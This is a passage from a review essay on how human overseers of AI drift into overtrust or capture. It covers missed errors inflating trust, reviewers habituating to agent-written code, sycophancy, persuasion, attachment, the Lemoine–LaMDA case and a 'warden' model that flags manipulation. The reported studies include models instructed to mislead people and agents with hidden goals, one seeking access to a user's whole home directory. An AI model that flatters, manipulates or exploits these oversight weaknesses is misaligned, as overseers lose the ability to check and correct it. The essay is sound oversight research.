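Moray and Inagaki's objection is somewhat persuasive here, because nothing depended on the code. One participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and so didn't seem to need as much effort. But most of these participants thought the code was right, whereas someone who skips a check because it isn't worth the trouble should know that the code may be wrong.

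In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants did something beyond the compulsory checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

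Dissanayake and colleagues examined where checking failed. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its work. In 40, they checked for a risk that was relevant to the task, and in 35 of those the checks produced evidence of the actual defect. Participants overlooked that evidence in five tasks, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Less targeted checks led participants to resolve two more defects, which brings the total resolved to 28. In terms of the rule, many participants incurred c for a very low d.

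Some participants left the checking to the agent that had written the code. Hallsworth suggests this might be tempting because language models explain themselves fluently, and hedge and add caveats as if something inside them were watching for mistakes. Models are often bad at detecting their own errors, and Hallsworth thinks their way of writing may make overseers less suspicious of them than they would otherwise become. Hallsworth's essay is an opinion piece, and the experiment didn't test this idea by comparing agents that explained themselves with agents that didn't.

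Beginners resolved 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend is what one would expect if skill raises the chance that a check finds something. Experience with AI agents was not associated with resolving more defects. Beginners were not correspondingly less confident, which is worrying because an agent lets them produce code they couldn't have written or properly judged.

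The improvement in the second round came from better checks, not more checks. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks about 92% of the time in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 54.3% of second-round tasks, up from 30.6%. They may have learned from practice or from seeing their results. They may also have worked out what kind of study they were in, since one of them began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The agent's code was faulty in two of every three tasks, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than most overseers have.

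### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users. One had stopped checking a system's work after deciding it was doing a good job. Another recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it". The researchers therefore expected that a visible failure would make participants check the next tasks more carefully.

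Seeing a visible failure made little difference overall to how often participants resolved silent defects. They resolved 38.9% of those that came before the visible failure in a round and 40% of those that came after it. The researchers found a difference only when they looked at timing. Participants resolved 50% of the silent defects that came straight after a visible failure (12 of 24), but only 9.1% of those separated from the failure by one correct task (1 of 11). Perhaps a single success was enough to restore their trust.

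The second figure rests on 11 tasks done by six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If those people had caught one more defect, the rate would have doubled to 18%, and the difference would no longer be significant in a simple test on the task counts. The counts are also slightly uncertain, because 12 and 1 add up to 13 of 35 tasks, while the overall figure of 40% implies 14.

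The 9.1% is also suspiciously low. If a failure made people alert and the alertness then wore off, they should have returned to roughly the 38.9% they managed before any failure in the round. Differences in task difficulty don't seem to explain the gap, since it remained after the researchers adjusted for them. A correct task straight after a failure might reassure people more than a correct task on its own, but with six people, chance is at least as likely an explanation.

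## How does trust drift away from a model's real reliability?

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person relies on a system and how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on people working with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers in *Trust in automation*. They treat reliance as a behavior and trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance, for instance when an operator trusts a machine but has no time to switch it on.

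Parasuraman and Riley had already distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that works. Lee and See give examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. At some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

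An overseer can make both mistakes with the same model, perhaps by approving its database commands unread while rewriting its good tests. Lee and See would call this low specificity, because the overseer's trust doesn't match the model's ability at each job. They also distinguish calibration from resolution, which is poor when a large change in a system's ability changes people's trust only slightly.

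### Measuring calibration

An overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of calibration. If a model is right 95% of the time and an overseer accepts everything, reliance is close to reliability, but the overseer catches no errors. It is better to compare how often people rely on the model when it is right with how often they rely on it when it is wrong. The first figure is one minus the false-alarm rate, and the second is one minus the hit rate.

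*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Participants answered 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. The researchers had told the advisor to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong, and participants could change their answer after each short conversation. In the last of four experiments, the advisor was either OpenAI's GPT-5 or another participant. On the final question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant and was right about half the time.

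Participants adopted GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisors. If we count a refusal to switch as an objection, they objected to 37% of GPT-5's wrong answers (hits) and 22% of its right ones (false alarms). That gives a d′, a measure of how well they told wrong answers from right ones, of about 0.44, compared with about 0.83 for human advisors. However, GPT-5's 15-point gap was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference between it and the 32-point gap for human advisors.

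How much people say they trust a model may not predict how much they rely on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence behind a language model's claims about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model didn't change significantly. Some participants hardly edited the model's answers because they were short of time, which may have hidden an effect on reliance.

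### How missed errors count as successes

An overseer who misses an error usually records a success. To see what this does to trust, suppose that the overseer starts with no opinion about a model and treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). After finding *k* errors in *n* outputs, the overseer's best estimate of the error rate is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula behaves as if the overseer had already seen one faulty output and one sound one.

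Suppose the model's true error rate is 5%, so 200 outputs contain about 10 errors. An overseer who catches all of them estimates an error rate of 11/202, or 5.4%. One who catches 60% finds six and estimates 3.5%, and one who catches 20% finds two and estimates 1.5%. A perfect overseer of a model with a 1% error rate would also find two errors and make the same estimate.

When an overseer lowers their estimate of the model's error rate, checking seems less worthwhile, so they check less, catch a smaller share of the errors, and lower their estimate again. Suppose, for example, that an overseer catches 60% of errors when they believe the error rate is 5%, and that this catch rate falls in proportion to their estimate. They form a new estimate from each batch of 200 outputs, and the model never changes.

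| Batch | Catch rate | Errors found, on average | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6.0 | 3.5% |
| 2 | 42% | 4.2 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 31% | 3.1 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 24% | 2.4 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 2.0 | 1.5% |

After 1,000 outputs, the overseer catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, and the catch rate eventually levels off at about 15%. The proportional rule is invented, and an overseer who pooled all the batches would drift more slowly. The overseer follows the evidence they have, which leaves out the errors they missed through inattention, so this drift can happen even if they aren't lazy or fond of the model.

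An overseer who knew what fraction of a model's errors they catch could correct their estimate of its reliability. If they catch 20% of errors and have found two, the model has made about ten. But to measure that fraction, someone has to find the errors the overseer missed.

Jones and colleagues' third experiment shows how much depends on this. The 420 participants were psychology students who received advice from either GPT-4.5 or a one-line hint. For the first four questions, the advice was either always right or always wrong. The researchers randomly chose which participants would learn the correct answer after each question. On the fifth question, the advice argued against the answer the participant had been most confidently right about.

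In conversations with feedback, 67% of participants gave in to a model that had been right four times, and 21% gave in to one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants without feedback still noticed some of the earlier errors. When the model disagreed with them on the first four questions, they adopted its false answers 48% of the time and its true ones 81% of the time. But doubting it on those questions didn't make them rely on it less on the fifth. The formula assumes that overseers learn from every error they catch, so it may even be too optimistic.

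The experiments also depart from the derivation because the loop predicts a gradual rise in reliance, whereas reliance mostly started high and fell when people saw evidence of errors. On the first question of the fourth experiment, people gave in to GPT-5 83% of the time when it disagreed with them. A good record seemed to raise this rate somewhat, from 74% to 90% in the fairest comparison, though a different comparison left the rise in doubt. For many overseers, the problem may be that their trust never falls to where it should be. However, the experiment took students less than an hour or so, while an overseer has months to learn a model's habits.

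### What breaks the loop

A crash or a customer's complaint sometimes alerts the overseer to an error they missed. Jones and colleagues point out that such feedback is often late, and that a bad outcome may have many causes besides the model's advice. Some errors are never discovered, partly because a flawed program can seem to work well. An insecure program, for example, works as well as a secure one until somebody attacks it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that developers' trust in coding assistants stays high even though they have little evidence that the assistants are competent at security.

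An independent audit is quicker. The overseer who catches two of ten errors in 200 outputs approves the other 198, which still contain eight errors. A second person who thoroughly rechecks a random 50 of these will find two errors on average, with roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding none. That would usually be enough to show that the estimate of 1.5% is too low. The audit works only if the second person can find what the first one missed. If both miss the same kinds of error, the audit will seem to confirm the low estimate.

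Visible failures also lower trust, but not for everyone. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 computer science students who were learning to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. After a lecture in which the instructor showed Copilot getting things both right and wrong, 49% of the students said they trusted it more and 17% said less. They then spent ten days using it to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines, after which 39% reported more trust and 37% reported less.

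Of the students whose trust fell after the project, 54% mentioned incorrect code. But so did about a quarter of those whose trust had risen after the lecture, so incorrect code can accompany either a rise or a fall in trust. Knowing where a tool fails may make it feel safer to use. Over a third of all students finished the project thinking that Copilot needs a competent programmer to do some of the work, which is a more specific judgment than trusting it more or less. The study measured what students said, so it can't show whether they accepted less bad code. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, a visible failure did little overall to help people resolve the silent defects that followed.

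### When a good record doesn't carry over

Even an accurate estimate of reliability applies only to the model and tasks it was based on. When a developer releases a new version, the old record is evidence about a different system. The new version is probably better on average, but it may fail on tasks that the old one handled well and the overseer no longer checks.

A shift to harder tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose that a model gets 1% of easy tasks wrong and 40% of hard ones, and that 190 of an overseer's 200 tasks were easy. The overall error rate is about 3%. People tend to give harder tasks to a tool that has served them well, and if the overseer starts giving the model as many hard tasks as easy ones, the error rate rises to 20.5%. An overseer who remembers only the 3% figure will badly underestimate the new rate, even though the model hasn't changed.

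Rare severe failures are even harder to assess. By the 3/*n* rule, an overseer would have to check about 30,000 outputs properly, and find no severe failures, to rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

Accurate feedback can make this worse. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the model that had been right four times was wrong on the fifth question. Its wrong answer persuaded 67% of the participants who had received feedback confirming that its earlier answers were right, but 38% of those who had received no feedback.

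Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers gave it. A track record is evidence of performance, and people may be wrong when they infer the other two from it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants noticed that the consistently wrong model was often wrong. But they rated honest error about as likely an explanation as an instruction to mislead them, with averages of 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The researchers had instructed the model to mislead them. An overseer looking for sabotage needs to tell honest error from deliberate deception, and can't do that by counting errors.

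### Do experienced users of coding agents check less, or check differently?

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code has the largest dataset on how reliance varies with experience. By 750 sessions, users turned on full automatic approval about twice as often as newcomers did, though experienced users also interrupted the agent more often.

Users may be growing complacent. Automatic approval increased gradually, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust builds steadily. The agent's longest turns, or stretches of work between the user's messages, also grew gradually, from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, without the jumps at new model releases that one would expect if users were responding only to better models. But users may also have been setting longer tasks, and the product itself was improving.

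Anthropic favours the other reading, that watching and stepping in is a better strategy than approving each step. Approving everything by hand is the default setting, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to suit them. Software is also unusually easy to supervise this way, since a user can run the code and see if it works. Anthropic warns that the shift might be slower or look different in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

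The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for this reading than it first appears, because some of the extra interruptions probably replace rejections. Users who approve each step can stop the agent by rejecting a prompt, but once they turn the prompts off, they can only interrupt it. A fair comparison would add rejections and interruptions together at each level of experience. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

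The experienced users are an unusual group as well. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. Most people who distrusted the agent would have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions. Even the average user spends 20 hours a week with Claude Code, according to Anthropic.

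Both readings could be true of the same person, since a programmer who steers the work well can still miss a harmful command. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to spot such a command and stop it. Interrupting also doesn't help once the agent has taken an irreversible action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API are irreversible.

### Following the same people over time

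Comparing new and experienced users can't show whether anyone changed. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart, and note that little other research follows the same professionals for that long. The annual Stack Overflow survey of developers, for example, reaches different people each year. Vella and Blincoe cite its 2025 results, in which more developers distrusted the accuracy of AI output than trusted it, and the share with a favourable view of AI tools had fallen from over 70% to 60%. Contact with these tools hasn't made programmers as a group say that they trust them more.

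Studies that do follow individuals give mixed results. *Dear Diary* (Butler, 2024) combined a randomised trial at a large software company with a three-week diary study. Developers who regularly used AI coding tools came to find them more useful and enjoyable, but their views on whether the code was trustworthy stayed the same. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%, while people became less confident that they could verify its answers to harder problems. Each survey had only 21 to 36 respondents, and not always the same ones, so the results are at best a hint that people can rely on a model more while becoming less sure that they can check it.

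The clearest increase in trust was among people seeking personal advice. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Participants rated the model as increasingly competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice, but they rated its responses as about equally appropriate throughout. One group's model remembered nothing from previous days, so it couldn't build up knowledge of them, but its competence ratings rose just as fast.

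Trust appears to have grown through exposure alone, though participants may also have learned to ask better questions. The effects were small, at about 0.15 standard deviations per session for competence. The researchers tested over-reliance only once, after the last session, so they couldn't tell whether people accepted more bad suggestions than they would have on the first day.

Code reviewers are much closer to overseers, since their job is to accept or reject the work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) tracked 400 repeat reviewers over seven months, covering 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Between early and late reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Over the same period, approval of human-written code fell. The typical size of the submissions didn't change, and the shift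 still followed each reviewer's experience after Yu controlled for the date. Yu thinks habituation under a growing workload explains this better than well-founded trust does.

This is some of the best evidence for drift, though the agents or the people directing them may have learned what each project wanted. Reviews also took much longer to arrive. Yu interprets this as code waiting in a queue while reviewers spend less time inspecting it, but the delay could also mean that reviewers spent longer reading. Even at the end, most reviews didn't result in approval.

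*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), which analyses the same number of reviewers and reviews, reports that changes in reviewers' approval rates predicted later changes in how technical their comments were. The evidence for the reverse was much weaker. A manager who waited for comments to become vaguer would therefore probably notice the drift too late.

Human scrutiny may be falling for reasons that have little to do with trust in AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations and finds that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for both AI-written code and other code. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code in mid-2026 than in early 2024. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on that much more code, comments per line would have fallen by about 65%. However, the analysis could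 identify AI-written code only when the AI had left traces, so some of the "other" code was probably AI-written.

The same ambiguity arises when doctors edit AI-drafted notes, since fewer revisions could mean either better drafts or less careful reading. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that revisions fell slightly after the AI tool arrived, from 1.36 to 1.26 on average, but the change didn't differ significantly from the change among doctors without the tool.

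Reviewers often say they hold AI to a higher standard. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers and found that they were less willing to accept unexplained changes from AI than from humans, even when the code had passed its automatic checks. For changes meant to tidy code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. The researchers found no evidence that this caution varied with reviewing experience. But the survey measured stated willingness, and reviewers could sincerely hold this view while approving more and more AI-written code. Skitka's students, for example, relied heavily on an aid whose accuracy they underestimated.

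## Can long conversation change an overseer's beliefs and loyalties?

An overseer can overrate a model's reliability and still want to catch its mistakes. Capture is most serious when the overseer takes the model's side. Conversation seems the most likely way for this to happen, because a model can agree with the overseer, argue with them or make them feel understood. Researchers have run experiments on all three, mostly with paid volunteers who discussed politics or their private lives. None of the experiments involved people whose job was to oversee the model.

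### Agreement

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the person it is talking to. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often. When the models were given forum posts in which other readers judged that the poster had behaved badly, they sided with the poster 51% of the time.

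The researchers then had 800 people talk with a model for eight turns about a quarrel from their own lives. One version of the model approved of what the person had done, and the other disapproved. On a seven-point scale, people who got approval rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model's abilities 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were more inclined to use it again.

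Some of this gap must come from the disapproval. A neutral model would probably have had an effect in between, but the experiment didn't include one, and Cheng and colleagues note that people often take a neutral reply as approval.

Overseers rarely ask a model who was right in a quarrel, but a reviewer might well tell an agent that a failed test looks harmless. A sycophantic agent would agree, making the reviewer more confident in that judgment and more trusting of the agent. It would probably also agree if the reviewer suspected a fault, so its agreement doesn't always favour the agent, although the reviewer's extra trust does.

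A model may not need to flatter people to gain their trust and approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks with one of four versions of a model. They rated their trust in the ordinary version at 4.26 on average, and in a deliberately objective version at 3.73. The ordinary version also had the highest average satisfaction rating, ahead of two versions designed to be sycophantic. So people may rate a model lower just for being blunt, which is a problem if developers train models to please their raters.

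*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that an agreeable model can mislead even a perfectly logical person. Suppose an overseer thinks an agent is equally likely to handle every database change safely or to botch one in five. The overseer asks the agent for ten examples of its work, and all ten are sound. If the examples were a random sample, a careless agent would have only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of producing ten sound ones, so the overseer should now be about 90% confident that the agent is safe. But if the agent picked examples to fit what the overseer seemed to believe, it could have found ten sound ones whether or not it was careless, so the overseer should still be at 50%. An overseer who mistakes the picked examples for a random sample will therefore be 40 points too confident.

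In one experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers with a model's help. Those who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident over three rounds, a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Those who were shown random examples of the rule saw numbers that contradicted their guesses.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to search 1.5 million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chat service, for ones that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that went against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to create false beliefs. In these conversations, the model usually validated what the user already thought and rarely invented anything. In most of them, the distortion grew as the user sought more validation and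 built on it.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The low rate for software is somewhat reassuring, since most overseers do technical work. But the classifiers were designed to flag things like an AI confirming conspiracy theories or users delegating moral decisions to it. They would probably not have flagged a programmer who gradually came to accept an agent's account of code it had written.

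Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief. When they had acted on the model's advice and regretted it, their ratings were much lower than average. People evidently dislike being misled, but someone who has just adopted a false belief usually hasn't noticed. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether anyone's judgement changed over months.

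### Judgements that move towards the model's

Repeated exposure to a system's answers can change how people judge things on their own. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, and people working alone said "sad" 49.9% of the time.

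Participants then did 300 rounds with an AI system. In each round they gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI called about 65% of the sets sad, because it had learned from slightly biased human answers and exaggerated the bias. The share of sets that participants called sad before seeing the AI's answer rose from 51% at the start to 61% at the end.

People who saw other people's answers instead of the AI's didn't drift, but those answers were also less biased. Participants still drifted when the researchers told them that the AI's answers came from a person, but about half as far. So the AI's bias and its label as an AI both seem to have contributed to the drift.

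In another task, people estimated how many dots in a cloud were moving to the right, with help from an accurate algorithm, a biased one and an erratic one. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally. An overseer's sense of having stayed independent may therefore be unreliable.

This is some of the best evidence for a gradual shift, and it passes the first test of capture because the bias grew with exposure. The second test is less clear because, as Glickman and Sharot point out, it can be rational to learn from an AI that seems better than oneself, even if one also picks up its bias. On the third test, the participants moved towards the AI's answers but didn't necessarily grow fond of it. Even without feeling any loyalty, though, an overseer whose judgements had shifted towards the model's would find fewer faults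 in its work. However, the participants made snap judgements, while someone reviewing code has much more time and evidence.

### Persuasion

A model can also argue for a conclusion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models, most of which had instructions to change their minds. Conversations lasted about nine minutes and seven turns. Talking with GPT-4o moved people's views about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% more than the roughly 7 points from reading a 200-word message it wrote. With GPT-4.5, conversation moved people 52% more than a message did.

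A month after one short chat, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. An overseer, however, talks to the model every day. If 40% of a shift survived each month and each daily conversation added as much as the first, the total would level off at about 33 times the effect of one conversation. A 10-point shift would become 330 points on a 100-point scale, which is impossible, so later conversations must add much less. These trials can't show how much less, because they measured only one or two conversations per person. Researchers could use *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of people who discussed one topic with the same model over four weeks, to find out.

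Within a conversation, persuasion seems to depend more on the amount of information than on the number of turns. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had chosen the issues and been paid to research them. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

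The researchers then restricted a model to messages about as long as the debaters', delivered at about the same speed. Its advantage over debaters who had since been coached fell from 4.1 points to zero. The restricted model's conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted model, but its replies averaged 51 words, while unrestricted replies had averaged 294 in the first experiment. More turns without more content therefore didn't produce the same effect.

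Knowing the overseer well may not help a model much either. In the 2025 trials, giving models personal information about the people they were talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Telling models to provide facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade, but the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. This is worrying for oversight because agents already explain their work with more facts than most reviewers have time to check.

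Persuasion can also change people's actions more or less than it changes their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with models raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. Across the models and strategies tested, the effect on signing was unrelated to the effect on attitudes. A survey of overseers' opinions might therefore miss a change in what they approve.

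All of these models were instructed to persuade people, and most of the people had little at stake. An overseer's model normally has no such instruction. The trials show how much conversation can change someone's views, but they don't show how much ordinary work with a model does.

### Attachment

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial of chatbot use with 981 people, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who used the chatbot more each day ended the trial lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

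The effects of topic are more relevant to overseers. Personal conversations tended to produce slightly less dependence than open-ended ones, but among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. So discussing only work with a model may not protect an overseer from becoming attached to it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. They tested the versions on about 3,500 people, some for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions produced the most attachment, and stronger ones produced less. A month of conversation also changed people's beliefs about whether AI systems in general are conscious, but did not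 clearly benefit their psychological health.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no model, for three weeks. Those with a model discussed personal matters with it every other day. People with the sycophantic model felt more understood by it than people with the neutral model did. This feeling grew over time in both groups, but faster with the sycophantic model, even though neither model remembered earlier conversations. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

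Participants didn't become more certain of their views over the same period. People can therefore come to feel more understood without any change in how sure they are, and an attached overseer may not notice a change in their own opinions. The effects were small. On a seven-point scale, the gap between people's inclination to ask the AI and their inclination to ask those close to them was 0.37 points (0.19 standard deviations) narrower with the sycophantic model than with the neutral one.

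These trials measured loneliness, dependence and where people would turn for advice. To learn whether attachment weakens oversight, researchers would have to ask attached users to do something against the chatbot's apparent interests, such as reporting a fault that might get it withdrawn.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known tester to take a model's side was Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation. In autumn 2021 he began talking with LaMDA, Google's system for building chatbots, to test whether it would produce discriminatory or hateful speech. Tiku (2022) reported in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, in The Washington Post, that the conversations turned to religion, rights and personhood, and that LaMDA changed Lemoine's mind about one of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

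By April 2022, Lemoine was telling Google executives that LaMDA was sentient. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of a congressional committee about what he considered unethical conduct by Google. In June, Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules. Before he lost access to his account, he wrote to about 200 colleagues asking them to take good care of LaMDA while he was away. Google dismissed him in July.

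Google said its reviewers had found no evidence for Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient, and most outside experts agreed. But that doesn't settle whether Lemoine was captured, because a person can reach a true or false belief either by weighing the evidence carefully or through influence alone.

The way Lemoine formed his view does look like capture. His view developed over months of conversation and clearly favoured the model. Much of his evidence was what LaMDA wrote about itself. A system trained on human writing can produce moving statements about its feelings whether or not it has any, so reading more of them should have added little to his confidence. He also told the newspaper that he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and had then run experiments to try to prove it.

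That last detail also suggests a different explanation. Lemoine may have been unusually open to the idea before he spoke to LaMDA. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with the system, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. By that account, long conversation with LaMDA seldom turned testers into advocates, though it would not include testers who quietly became more lenient. LaMDA was also much less capable than current models.

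### From users to overseers

Mitchell and colleagues cite the findings of Cheng's and Sharma's teams to argue that contact with AI weakens the independence and scepticism that oversight requires. Their position paper infers this effect on overseers from findings about users. None of the studies described here measured whether red-teamers, raters or laboratory staff become more loyal to a model over time.

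Overseers are supposed to be suspicious, but that may not protect them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a mild form of suspicion in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic model, and showed some of them a banner throughout warning that the model might agree with them even when they were wrong. The warning slightly lowered people's trust in the model, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it didn't reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends.

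The result doesn't rule out a small protective effect. The warning could have reduced people's sense of being in the right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Similarly, when Cheng and colleagues told people that advice came from either an AI or a person, they trusted the advice labelled as AI less but were influenced by it just as much. Unlike people who only read a warning, red-teamers look for particular faults and can test what the model tells them. That probably protects them on questions they can test, but less on questions such as whether a restriction is fair to the model.

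Overseers who respect a model may be more easily influenced by it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, sycophantic advice had more effect on people who considered the adviser objective. In another, it strengthened people's belief that they were in the right, and the effect was larger for those with a positive attitude to AI. People who work at AI companies probably think more highly of their models than the average volunteer does, often with good reason.

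Expertise may protect overseers somewhat. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is modest, and it applies to the models' lead over human persuaders, not the models' total effect.

Colleagues could also help by disagreeing with an overseer who has started to make excuses for a model. But an overseer who finds the model easier to talk to may consult colleagues less. In the three-week trial, the sycophantic model came close to rivalling friends and family as a source of personal advice, though it didn't measurably reduce the time people spent with others. Colleagues who use the same model all day may also have started to make excuses for it. Even when colleagues do disagree, they may not succeed, as Lemoine's colleagues failed to change his mind.

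Overseers differ from volunteers most in how much they talk with models. Cheng and colleagues' volunteers had eight exchanges with a model, whereas the people with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms averaged about 2,700 in a year. The effects might build up over that time, or the overseers might get used to the flattery and discount it.

Overseers may also change their minds for good reasons. Among people who worked with Glickman and Sharot's accurate algorithm, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A growing shift towards a model can therefore be ordinary learning. It matters whether the evidence would also persuade a competent colleague who hadn't spent months talking to the model. A red-teamer who wants to lift a restriction would persuade that colleague by showing that 3,000 properly checked outputs contained no harm, but probably not by arguing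 that the model "wouldn't do that".

A laboratory could measure drift in loyalty directly by randomly assigning new red-teamers to many or few hours of open conversation with a model, and later having them all grade the same transcripts, some with known faults. Each transcript would carry that model's name for half of the graders and another model's name for the other half. If long conversation creates loyalty, the red-teamers who talked with the model most should excuse more faults when they think a transcript came from it.

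### A second model that warns the person

When a model is deliberately steering someone, another model may be able to notice. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people each make four decisions in conversation with a model. Participants chose whom to hire, which fund to invest in, what strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding agent. In two of the four conversations, the model had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate. For some participants, a second model (the warden) read the conversation and privately warned them when it suspected manipulation. The warden couldn't block or change anything the first model wrote.

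The warden reduced how often the model achieved its hidden goal from 65.4% to 30.4%, although the warden was the weaker of the two models. In the task closest to an overseer's work, the coding agent tried to get access to the person's whole home directory, and the warden cut its success rate by 39 percentage points. The smallest reduction, 19 points in the hiring task, was not statistically significant.

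The warnings worked much better than the banner did in the warning-label experiment, perhaps because they appeared at the moment of manipulation and responded to what the model had just written. The two experiments also differed in almost every other way. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know how much of the benefit came from the advice and how much from the warden's presence.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the first model was honest, people with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. The table applies both figures to 1,000 conversations, using hypothetical shares of manipulative conversations.

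| Share of conversations that are manipulative | Manipulations prevented | Good decisions lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 175 | 43 |
| 20% | 70 | 69 |
| 5% | 18 | 82 |
| 1% | 4 | 85 |

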